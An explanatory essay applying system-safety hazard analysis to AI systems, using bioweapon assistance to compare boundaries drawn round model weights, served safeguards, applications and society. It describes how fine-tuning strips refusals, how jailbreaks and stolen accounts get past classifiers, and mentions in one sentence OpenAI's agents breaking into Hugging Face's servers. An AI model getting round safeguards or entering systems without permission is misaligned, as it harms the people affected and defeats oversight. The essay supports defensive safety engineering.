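# How the hazards of an AI system depend on where its boundary is drawn

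## What is a hazard, and why does it depend on where the boundary is drawn?

System safety is a branch of engineering that looks for ways a complex system could cause harm, while its designers can still change the design. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) traces the field to American aerospace engineers who worked on military aircraft and ballistic missiles in the 1950s, and applies it to chemical plants, trains and air traffic control. Its central term, "hazard", means a condition of the system that the designers can do something about. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers anything dangerous, such as a poison or a cliff. What counts as a hazard therefore depends on where someone decides the system ends.

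There is no settled place to draw the boundary of an AI system. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. The company that trained it usually adds filters and account checks. A second company may build a product on top, and people then use that product in a world that also has laboratories, suppliers, police forces and hospitals. The boundary could include only the weights or extend to any of these other layers. An engineer who includes only the weights will list different hazards from one who also includes the hospitals, even if both worry about the same deaths.

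### Loss, system and hazard

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) provides a precise set of definitions. This method of hazard analysis starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the control failures that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe it in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide for working engineers.

Stakeholders first name the losses. A loss is harm to something they value, such as lives, a vehicle, a scientific mission, confidential information or a company's reputation. Leveson and Thomas accept any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, but ask that the wording leave out causes. A loss could be written as "people die in a crash" but not as "the brakes fail", because brake failure is only one of many possible causes of a crash.

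A system is a set of components that act together towards a common goal. Leveson and Thomas call it an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and point out that two people who model an airport may include different parts. The system boundary is the line the analyst draws between the system and its environment, which is everything outside the line that can still affect whether a loss occurs. At any time the system is in some state, which for an airport might include the number of passengers waiting at a gate and which aircraft are taxiing. Which of these properties matter depends on where the analyst draws the boundary.

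Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a hazard: it is a state of the system, it will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and the designers want to prevent it.

A hazard must be a state of the system as a whole. People in aviation often call a mountain in an aircraft's path a hazard, but for Leveson the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain, because only the flight path can change. The same criterion rules out component faults. A hydraulic leak may cause a hazard, but an analyst who lists the leak as a hazard has already started guessing at causes and may stop looking for others.

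There must also be a worst-case environment in which the state leads to a loss. Nobody has to show that it always does. If a plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it away from every house, no one dies, and the release was a hazard all the same. Leveson compresses the idea into one line:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

If the right environmental conditions are missing, engineers usually speak of an incident.

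Lastly, the state has to be one that the designers want to keep the system out of. An aircraft in flight could crash, so it arguably meets the first two criteria, but designers want aircraft to fly. They want to keep two aircraft from getting closer together than the minimum separation, so that is the hazard. In a later article, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026), Leveson describes a hazardous state as one for which there are conditions under which a loss can occur. That wording alone would count an aircraft in flight as hazardous. Only her stated goal of keeping the system out of such states excludes it.

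Leveson and Thomas also write hazards in a fixed form that names the system, the unsafe condition, and the losses that condition can lead to. Two of their examples follow.

| System | Unsafe condition | Link to losses |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | violate minimum separation standards in flight | loss of life or injury; loss of the vehicle; loss of mission; loss of customer satisfaction |
| Nuclear power plant | releases dangerous materials | loss of life or injury; loss of mission; environmental loss; loss of power generation |

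The form helps to expose empty entries. "The assistant gives an unsafe answer" fills the slots but gives a designer no information, because the list of hazards is where the analyst has to specify what "unsafe" means. Leveson and Thomas warn against the word for that reason. A well-written hazard can be inverted to give a safety constraint (aircraft must keep the minimum separation), and the link to losses lets anyone trace the constraint back to its purpose.

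### Why the boundary is a choice

Leveson argues that a system is an abstraction, so whoever defines it can draw its boundary anywhere. The boundary determines which of the conditions behind an accident belong to the hazard and which belong to the environment. Since no fact makes one boundary more correct than another, Leveson chooses the most useful one. Designers use a list of hazards to identify what to eliminate or control, and they can eliminate or control only conditions within their design space. The most useful boundary therefore includes the conditions related to the accident over which the designer has at least some control.

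*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, illustrates the rule with a building firm that repairs a roof. The firm worries about workers falling from unfenced edges. It can put up fences on the house under repair but not on the neighbour's, however steep the neighbour's roof is, so the boundary runs around the house under repair.

Leveson and Thomas define control broadly, to include mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, laws and workplace culture. A stricter definition is more helpful when several parties share one system. Under this definition, a party controls a state if it can set or change that state, but not if it can only watch or influence it.

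Leveson's own worked example is a chemical plant with people living nearby. One could call the death of those residents the hazard, but that is the loss itself, and much of what leads to it lies beyond the plant's designers. For residents to die, the plant has to release something toxic, the wind has to carry it towards them, and they have to be living within reach. It will usually matter as well whether anyone evacuates them in time and whether doctors can treat them. Set out by who can act on each condition, her example looks like this:

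| Condition | Who has some control over it | Boundary round the plant | Boundary round plant, town and government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled release of toxic chemicals | Designers and operators; regulators through approvals and inspections | Hazard | Hazard |
| Homes close to the plant | Local government, through zoning | Environment | Hazard |
| No workable evacuation | Local or state government | Environment | Hazard |
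| No medical treatment ready | Government and health services | Environment | Hazard |
| Wind blowing towards the homes | Nobody | Environment | Environment |

For the plant designer, the hazard is an uncontrolled release. Whoever looks after the wider system has to consider that release as well as land use near the plant, evacuation and medical care. The plant is the same in both cases, but the wider system has more places where someone could intervene.

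The plant's designers still have to think about the town, even with the narrow list. Leveson holds them responsible for giving the authorities the information needed for emergency planning. She also notes that environments drift. For example, a company may build a dangerous plant far from any town, and over the years people move closer because the jobs are there or the land is cheap. The worst-case clause in the definition already covers this, because a designer who has to assume the worst environment has to prevent the release even while nobody lives nearby.

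Two parties can also share a hazard but have different responsibilities for it. Regulators and plant designers both care about features that could let chemicals escape, but regulators may only approve designs and inspect construction, while designers have to create a plant that contains the chemicals.

If engineers consider only one part of a larger system, they may have to make heavy compromises in that part to control a hazard that would have been easier to control elsewhere. Leveson gives the example of a hazard in launching a spacecraft, which engineers might control through the spacecraft's design, the launch pad, the launch procedures or the launch control system. A team that looks only at the spacecraft will have to control the hazard entirely through the spacecraft's design. She therefore wants the analysis to start with the larger system and derive each component's requirements from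 it. In another example, which she works out at length, an automatic door has further hazards once someone fits it to a train.

If analysts may draw the boundary anywhere, a company could draw it tightly, classify everything dangerous as part of the environment, and report that its system has no hazards. Leveson guards against this by working from the top down, which makes each designer responsible for the factors they can control and for any requirements set by a designer at a higher level. This works only if someone designs the larger system. A town has a planning office to do that, but it is much less clear who would do it for a general-purpose AI model that serves thousands of different products.

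Critics with a background in system safety think that AI research draws system boundaries too narrowly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, which defines the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. On the critics' reading, that definition implies a boundary around the model, its filters and its interface, and so leaves out bans, protocols and training requirements. They concede that the definition also mentions nefarious use, which leaves room to consider the wider system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the stronger argument that calling a component safe means little without a context of use, and that the line between a system and its environment is often changeable and hard to define firmly.

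That last point is fair, but it is a problem only for someone who expects a single true list of hazards. In Leveson's view, no set of hazards is right or wrong, and stakeholders agree on which ones are important to avoid. Moving the boundary does cause problems when an analyst does it partway through an argument, for instance by counting a filter as part of the system when praising it but not when it fails.

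### A wider definition: "potential source of harm"

Most published safety standards start from a different definition. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, tell the writers of standards how to handle safety in *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The United Kingdom's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) uses the same definition of a hazard in its lexicon of risk terms, and IEC repeats it in its vocabulary, with "drowning hazard" and "toxic hazard" among the examples. Guide 51 is still current as a base text, since IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it.

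This short definition covers much that Leveson's excludes. It covers things as well as states, and OPSS remarks that it is wide enough for products, substances, processes and premises. It also covers features of the surroundings, such as the mountain, and the normal working condition of the system. Leveson objects most to including the normal working condition, because almost every state of a system has the potential to do harm. Even an aircraft in the air has that potential, and the designer of an air traffic control system can do very little about aircraft leaving the ground.

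Under Guide 51, the chemicals in the plant's tank are a hazard from the day of the first delivery. Their release is a "hazardous event", and a "hazardous situation" exists once people come within the hazard's reach. Under Leveson's definition, a full, sound tank is part of the plant's normal operation, and the hazard begins when the chemicals get out of control.

The aims differ too. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems include hazards, and ask designers to reduce the resulting risk to a tolerable level. They still rank eliminating a hazard through inherently safe design above adding guards or warnings. For Leveson, a hazard is a state the system should never be in. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws the same contrast between safety claims that cover every foreseen state and risk management, which keeps the probability of loss below some bound.

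Guide 51 defines "harm" more narrowly than Leveson and Thomas define "loss". Harm covers health, property and the environment, so a failed research project does not count unless someone is hurt or something is damaged in the process. Leveson and Thomas would list the failure itself as a loss if a stakeholder cared about it.

AI researchers use both vocabularies, sometimes in the same sentence. Rismani and colleagues, for example, describe hazards as system states or conditions that could be a potential source of harm, and add that analysts define them per system boundary. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stay closer to the standards and take their definitions from Guide 51. They write about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. One of the two hazardous events in their worked example is "CBRN capabilities",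 meaning a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trace this ability to the model's training data, which include relevant topics and are too vast for developers to design the problem out completely. They therefore propose to reduce the risk with training on human feedback and further guardrails, and to document and manage the risk that remains. They apply Guide 51's reasoning consistently, since they treat the source of harm as staying in place while the risk from it is reduced.

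The same entry is incomplete by Leveson's criteria. A model's ability in biology is a state of the system, and there is surely some worst-case environment in which it leads to deaths. But a hazard must also be a state the designers want to prevent, and they may not want to prevent this one, because a model that is useful to vaccine researchers needs much of the same knowledge. Whether the ability is a state the system needs, like an aircraft being in flight, or one to prevent, like two aircraft being too close together, depends on how specific the ability is and on what else inside the boundary the designers can work on.

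Guide 51's definition works well for listing everything that might hurt someone. It helps little in comparing boundaries, because a toxic chemical is a potential source of harm wherever the analyst draws the boundary. Leveson's definition suits that comparison better, because what counts as a hazard under it depends on the boundary.

### One harm and four boundaries

Suppose that a person wants to build a biological weapon and asks an AI system for technical help. Two losses are at stake:

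- **L-1:** people are killed or injured.
- **L-2:** legitimate research or medical work is lost.

The path to L-1 has six links. Someone forms the intention to cause harm, then sends a request to an AI system. The system's answer may contain actionable assistance, which is help specific and correct enough to move the person closer to carrying out the harm. The person then has to obtain materials. The fifth link is execution, the attempt to make and use the weapon. The last is the public response, because how soon health services notice an outbreak, and how well they treat and contain it, will affect how many people die.

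The chain is a simplification that shows where each boundary falls. Leveson and Thomas built STPA partly because they distrust models that treat an accident as a simple chain of events. In a real attempt, a failure during execution would send the person back to ask another question. The third link also doesn't require AI, since people can learn from books and colleagues. An AI system's contribution is its uplift, the increase in risk compared with the same world without that system.

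L-2 branches off from the same early links. A scientist working on a vaccine may send a request that closely resembles the attacker's, and if the system refuses it, legitimate work suffers. Without L-2, hazard analysis would be trivial, because a system that refused every question about biology could never contribute to L-1 through its answers. L-2 makes answering such questions part of the system's purpose, so answering them is not in itself a hazard, just as flying is not in itself a hazard for an aircraft.

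Four parties are involved. The developer trains the model, the operator runs an application on it, the host serves or distributes copies of the weights, and the user asks the questions. One company may have several of these roles. The four boundaries are as follows.

- **Weights boundary:** the system is the trained parameters and the copies of them, with nothing around them.
- **Safeguarded-model boundary:** the system is the model as its developer serves it, with its training to refuse some requests, the classifiers (automatic filters) that check what goes in and comes out, and the developer's own account checks.
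- **Application boundary:** the system is a product that an operator builds on the served model, with its instructions, tools, stored data, memory and end users' accounts.
- **Society boundary:** the system includes users, suppliers, laboratories, regulators, police and health services as well as the technology.

They cut the chain in these places:

| Link | Weights | Safeguarded model | Application | Society |
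|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | outside | outside | outside | inside |
| Request | outside | inside, once it reaches the developer's service | inside, with whatever the product has stored about the user | inside |
| Answer | only the capacity to produce one is inside | inside | inside, with whatever the product's tools add | inside |
| Materials | outside | outside | outside | inside |
| Execution | outside | outside | outside | inside |
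| Public response | outside | outside | outside | inside |

The boundaries of the safeguarded model and the application cross the chain at the same two points, before the request and after the answer, but the two systems differ in the components between those points and in who runs them. Those components can add hazards. Leveson found, for example, that a device that warns pilots of collisions can also contribute to them.

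Drawing the boundary around society keeps the whole chain inside the system, but it fits poorly with Leveson's rule that a useful boundary includes what the designer partly controls. Nobody sets another person's intention. Laws and the prospect of arrest influence it, which counts as control in Leveson and Thomas's broad sense but not in the strict one, so this boundary includes something that nobody strictly controls.

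At the three narrower boundaries, the intention of the person asking is part of the environment. The system can at best use what reaches it, such as the wording of a request or the history of an account, to infer whether that person is a would-be killer or a vaccine researcher. The weights on their own have no account to check and keep no record of requests.

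## What is the hazard if the system is only the model weights?

The narrowest of the four boundaries contains only the trained weights and their copies. Nothing inside it seems hazardous at first, because a file of numbers on a disk can't answer questions by itself. Someone has to load it onto suitable computers, run it and type a request, and all of that happens in the environment.

Under Leveson's definition, a system can be in a hazardous state without doing anything. The worst-case environment for a set of weights includes someone who has the computers to run them and wants to kill people, so the weights can be in a hazardous state even while nobody is using them.

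The relevant states are how much dangerous knowledge the weights hold, how easily further training would restore knowledge that the developer removed, and who has copies. Further training mostly means fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model a little more on examples they choose. Control over all three states changes once a copy leaves the developer.

| State of the weights | While only the developer has them | Once others have copies |
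|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge they hold | The developer sets it, mainly by choosing the training data | Each holder can change it in their own copy |
| Effort needed to restore removed knowledge | The developer influences it through the method of removal | Nobody controls it, and it falls as computing gets cheaper |
| Who holds copies | The developer controls it, as far as its security holds | Nobody can reliably reduce the number |

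### From "biological capability" to a usable hazard

The obvious entry "the model has biological capability" does not meet the third criterion, because lawful biology needs much of the same capability. "CBRN capabilities", in the safety case by Feakins and colleagues, has the same problem. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into antidotes and vaccines. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reports the same view from OpenAI. Inverting the entry gives the safety constraint "the model must not have biological capability", and a developer who obeyed it would cause L-2, the loss of legitimate research.

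Biological capability can be divided, however. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents carry out several kinds of biology tasks. It recommends restricting one of these abilities for everyone and offering two others through tiered access. A developer can want to prevent a model from having one biological ability while keeping the rest. That suggests replacing "biological capability" with "actionable assistance with a biological weapon".

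Even the narrower wording is not yet a hazard. A developer might deliberately keep a model with such knowledge on its own machines, say for a few vetted researchers who work on defences. What it wants to prevent is that model reaching people it can't supervise. It also can't take much comfort from weights that are harmless today if a holder could make them harmful with a little work. Put together, these points give:

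> Weights that yield actionable assistance with a biological weapon, as they stand or after modest further training, are held by someone the developer cannot stop from running them. [L-1]

A university that downloads weights with useful knowledge of weapons puts them in the hazardous state, even if it wants them for cancer research. Weights without such knowledge are not hazardous in this sense, however many people have them.

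The word "modest" is the weak point of the statement, because an amount of training that is out of reach for one person is routine for a company with its own computers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers describe potential attackers in more detail before a release. Without such a description, nobody can decide whether a given set of weights meets the condition.

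### Secret, stolen and released weights

The weights are not in the hazardous state while only the developer holds them, whatever they contain. Customers who send requests to the developer's service never receive the weights, and the developer can refuse to run them for those customers. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic recently found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because the weights were on computers it controlled.

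Theft creates the hazard without changing the weights. The developer may not notice, and even if it does, it can only alter its own copies. Stolen weights could also be more dangerous than openly released ones, because a developer that expects to keep its weights secret can rely on filters around the model and has less reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. Someone who steals the weights can then run the model without those filters.

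With an open release, the developer gives up control of the weights on purpose. If the weights yield actionable assistance, the hazard begins when the first person downloads them. The host can delete its copy, but not the copies on other people's machines. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A developer that finds a mistake can publish a better version, but anyone can keep the old one.

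Released weights can also become hazardous later because their environment changes, as a chemical plant's does. Making them dangerous may take an expensive effort at release but only a modest one five years later, when computing costs less and more relevant data is public. The developer has to consider this before release, because it can do nothing about the weights afterwards. Developers of AI tools built specifically for biology often don't consider it at all. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the choice to release open components is frequently made by default.

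Open release can still be a good decision. CBS News also reports that in a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that open weights increase transparency and help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models misclassified their work as an attack. A vaccine researcher whose requests a closed model refuses could also need an open-weight model, so open release can reduce L-2 while it raises the chance of L-1.

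### Can the developer take the knowledge out?

Most models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after they have absorbed the dangerous knowledge. These refusals offer weak protection once someone else has the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that they are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model have done little better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) surveyed earlier work and found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could consistently undo the erasure.

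O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of the weights from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model learned from the full text collection. For the others, a filter flagged every document that contained at least two keywords from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a trained classifier in the final stage to let harmless documents back in. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

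O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering without handling dangerous material by using WMDP-Bio, a set of exam questions whose answers are harmless but tend to go with knowledge of biological threats. In a strict form of the test, which doesn't show the model the possible answers together, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of closely related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and held out more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened those added protections, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

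It is less clear whether this puts the weights beyond "modest further training". The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which many small companies could afford, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be the data. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of actually dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how much expertise an attacker would need.

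Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, the models did well. A second protection, which disrupts how a model processes such topics, stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the text could simply read it, so the model may give little extra help. This is convincing for looking up facts but less so for applying them, since a novice might gain a good deal from an explanation.

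The loss in L-2 is hard to judge from the study. O'Brien and colleagues saw no drop in ability outside biology and only minor effects on school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of those checks because the subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. A vaccine researcher would want to know about those subjects, and filtered weights withhold the knowledge from every user. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also raises a political objection, warning that the same filtering can remove historical events or viewpoints from what a model knows.

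Later research has mostly tried to make removal more precise or more durable.

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This did less damage to other abilities for the same effect. In their largest models it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 7,000 in computing power, and the effect grew with model size.
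- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer a subject into one part of the weights during training, so that the developer can erase that part afterwards. On biology articles from Wikipedia it gave a better trade-off than filtering, and it coped better with wrongly labelled documents. In principle the developer could keep the version from before the erasure for vetted researchers, which would reduce L-2.
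- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model, at intervals, to do worse on it. For a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as after filtering alone.

These are good results on small models and harmless substitutes. By comparison, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of the company's first open-weight model as 501.3 billion parameters.

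The evidence is weaker for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The developers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left large amounts of viral data out of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the findings from language models apply to these models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could in some cases recover the excluded knowledge quickly. The missing data is often still on the web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes, so an outsider can train the model on it.

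### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it examined almost exactly the condition in the hazard statement. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually report how often an open model refuses harmful requests, which describes only the released version. Reflection's report still leads with such a figure, stating that Beam refuses 88.9% of harmful requests. A determined holder of the weights can change that behaviour through further training, so the figure describes the weights "as they stand" and gives little indication of how they would behave afterwards.

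Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. These resources are well beyond "modest", so the test gives a result closer to an upper limit on the hazard. Further training reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's general ability. They then trained it to solve biology problems and use a web browser.

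OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" in biology. "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. On OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model of the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High".

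OpenAI used only about half as much of several kinds of biology data for gpt-oss as for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, and the two models differ in other ways. But it does suggest that a developer can't claim much credit for a partial reduction.

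OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add anything to the open models already available, and found that on most tests another open model scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already do with them. This second question is about uplift, which can be small even when the hazard is present, because a new open model adds little if an equally dangerous one is already available. Wallace and colleagues recognized that a series of releases could each add a little and together bring open models to the "High" level, without any single step looking alarming.

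### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models have since passed o3, the model OpenAI used as its yardstick. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In its May 2026 table, gpt-oss scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology separately. Still, OpenAI's 2025 comparison is weak evidence of what open-weight models can do now.

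Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a gap of 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in computer security.

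There is less public evidence for biology. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5, a closed model, and found that they exceeded all the human experts' scores on tests of expert-level knowledge. If the four-month lag held for biology, open weights of similar ability would have arrived around August. That estimate fits RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology. Her team tested several open-weight models, found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading models, and could remove their safeguards easily and at low cost.

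Guerra also stresses that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, and she finds the risk of the whole process very hard to test. This limits any estimate of how likely L-1 is, but it matters less for whether the hazard exists, because the worst case assumes that the remaining steps succeed. It is still uncertain whether the model's answers are specific and correct enough to count as actionable. Expert-level test scores make that likely for some current open weights, but they do not show that the answers would work in a laboratory.

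### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would probably object to drawing the boundary at the model weights. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, and that with few exceptions nobody can settle safety questions by looking at the model alone.

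Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link, is usually an ordinary email. The harm is in the linked page, which the sender never has to show the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They add that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the weapon. Defences should therefore be mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its answers.

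They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also don't think that training models to refuse is useless.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts much of this but rejects the general rule. Some protections make sense in the model, and others in the system around it or the setting where it is used. He thinks choosing where to put them takes skill, and that a blanket statement excluding either place doesn't help.

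The hazard definition shows where they disagree. We can ask whether weights could contribute to deaths without knowing how any particular person will use them, because the worst-case clause supplies the context. The third criterion does depend on context, because whether a developer should want to keep some piece of knowledge out of the weights depends on who else needs it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about general biology. A useful model should include techniques that thousands of laboratories use every day, and no one can determine from the weights which users have a lawful purpose. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note that traditional safety engineering also assesses a system in its context of use, while work on frontier AI typically considers the model apart from any application.

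O'Keefe's position fits the narrower knowledge that is useful for a weapon and has few lawful uses. The developer can make one decision before training about whether to filter out all of this knowledge, weighing the few researchers who would miss it against everyone who might misuse it. The model then doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. If the developer plans to release the weights, this is also nearly its last chance to act. The decision is harder for the large area in between, such as much of virology, where the knowledge is dangerous and many people need it.

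The claim that the information is already on the internet is also weaker than it was. For one of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, scientists wrote questions about diagnosing errors in laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. Models now give some useful answers to such questions, which a search engine does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about materials and laboratory work has held up better, and Guerra made a very similar point in 2026.

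They also name an advantage of closed models that affects the hazard statement. A company that runs the model can review hundreds of requests from one account and spot misuse that no single request would reveal, and the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Open-weight developers lose this advantage when they release the weights, as do closed developers for any stolen copy.

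## What is the hazard when safeguards are part of the system?

A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can put safeguards between the model and the people who use it. With those safeguards inside the boundary, the hazard becomes:

> The served model gives actionable assistance with a biological weapon to an account not cleared to receive it. [L-1]

The weights may be the same as before, but dangerous knowledge in them is now a normal operating state, like an aircraft being in the air. The developer wants to stop certain answers from reaching certain accounts. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so an analyst who looked only at the weights could not tell them apart. Fable 5.1 is generally available. Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences,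 is available only to customers in the company's trusted access programmes.

The hazard statement refers to an account because the developer can set an account's status but can't see who is typing. If someone steals the login of a vetted laboratory, an analyst should treat the account as uncleared from the moment of the theft, even if the developer hasn't noticed. An account may also belong to a company with thousands of customers whom the developer has never checked.

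### What each safeguard does

Four states largely determine whether the served model reaches this hazard, and the developer has at least some control over each of them.

| State | Safeguards that act on it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses | Refusal training | The model answers a request for help with a weapon |
| What the classifiers do with an exchange | Input and output classifiers | They let a harmful answer through, or nobody has switched them on |
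| Status of the account | Identity checks, suspensions, bans, vetting of researchers | A banned user opens a new account, or an attacker gets hold of a vetted one |
| How long a known weakness stays open | Rewards for reports, monitoring, repairs | People use the weakness before the developer closes it |

Like a hydraulic leak in an aircraft, the entries in the last column are possible causes, not hazards. For example, a classifier's mistake does no harm if the model refuses anyway.

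Refusal training adds little protection against people who are determined to get round it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test using a sample of prompts that outside testers had used to try to get weapons information from a Claude model. A model with no refusal training gave substantial answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training reduced this to about 14%. A classifier on the input reduced it to 2%, and adding another on the output reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the original question while trying to get past the safeguards.

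Anthropic writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules on permitted and forbidden content, then trains its classifiers on examples of both kinds generated by a language model. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the output classifier rates the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement against biological misuse. According to *Exstill* (2026), a fast classifier identified the topic of each exchange between users and GPT-5's thinking models, and a reasoning model then determined whether the user could see the response.

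A system can block a request without refusing it. For example, Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, passes blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might use account checks. The developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that, in practice, Anthropic removes users who persistently try to get around its safeguards.

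The time needed for repairs is easy to overlook because it isn't a distinct component. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), in which the company argues that it meets one of its own safety standards, says that adjusting the classifiers can often take 1 to 10 days, while a weakness that calls for a new kind of defence may take weeks or months. To find weaknesses, Anthropic offers rewards of $1,500 to $26,000, runs slower and more powerful classifiers over past conversations, and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets.

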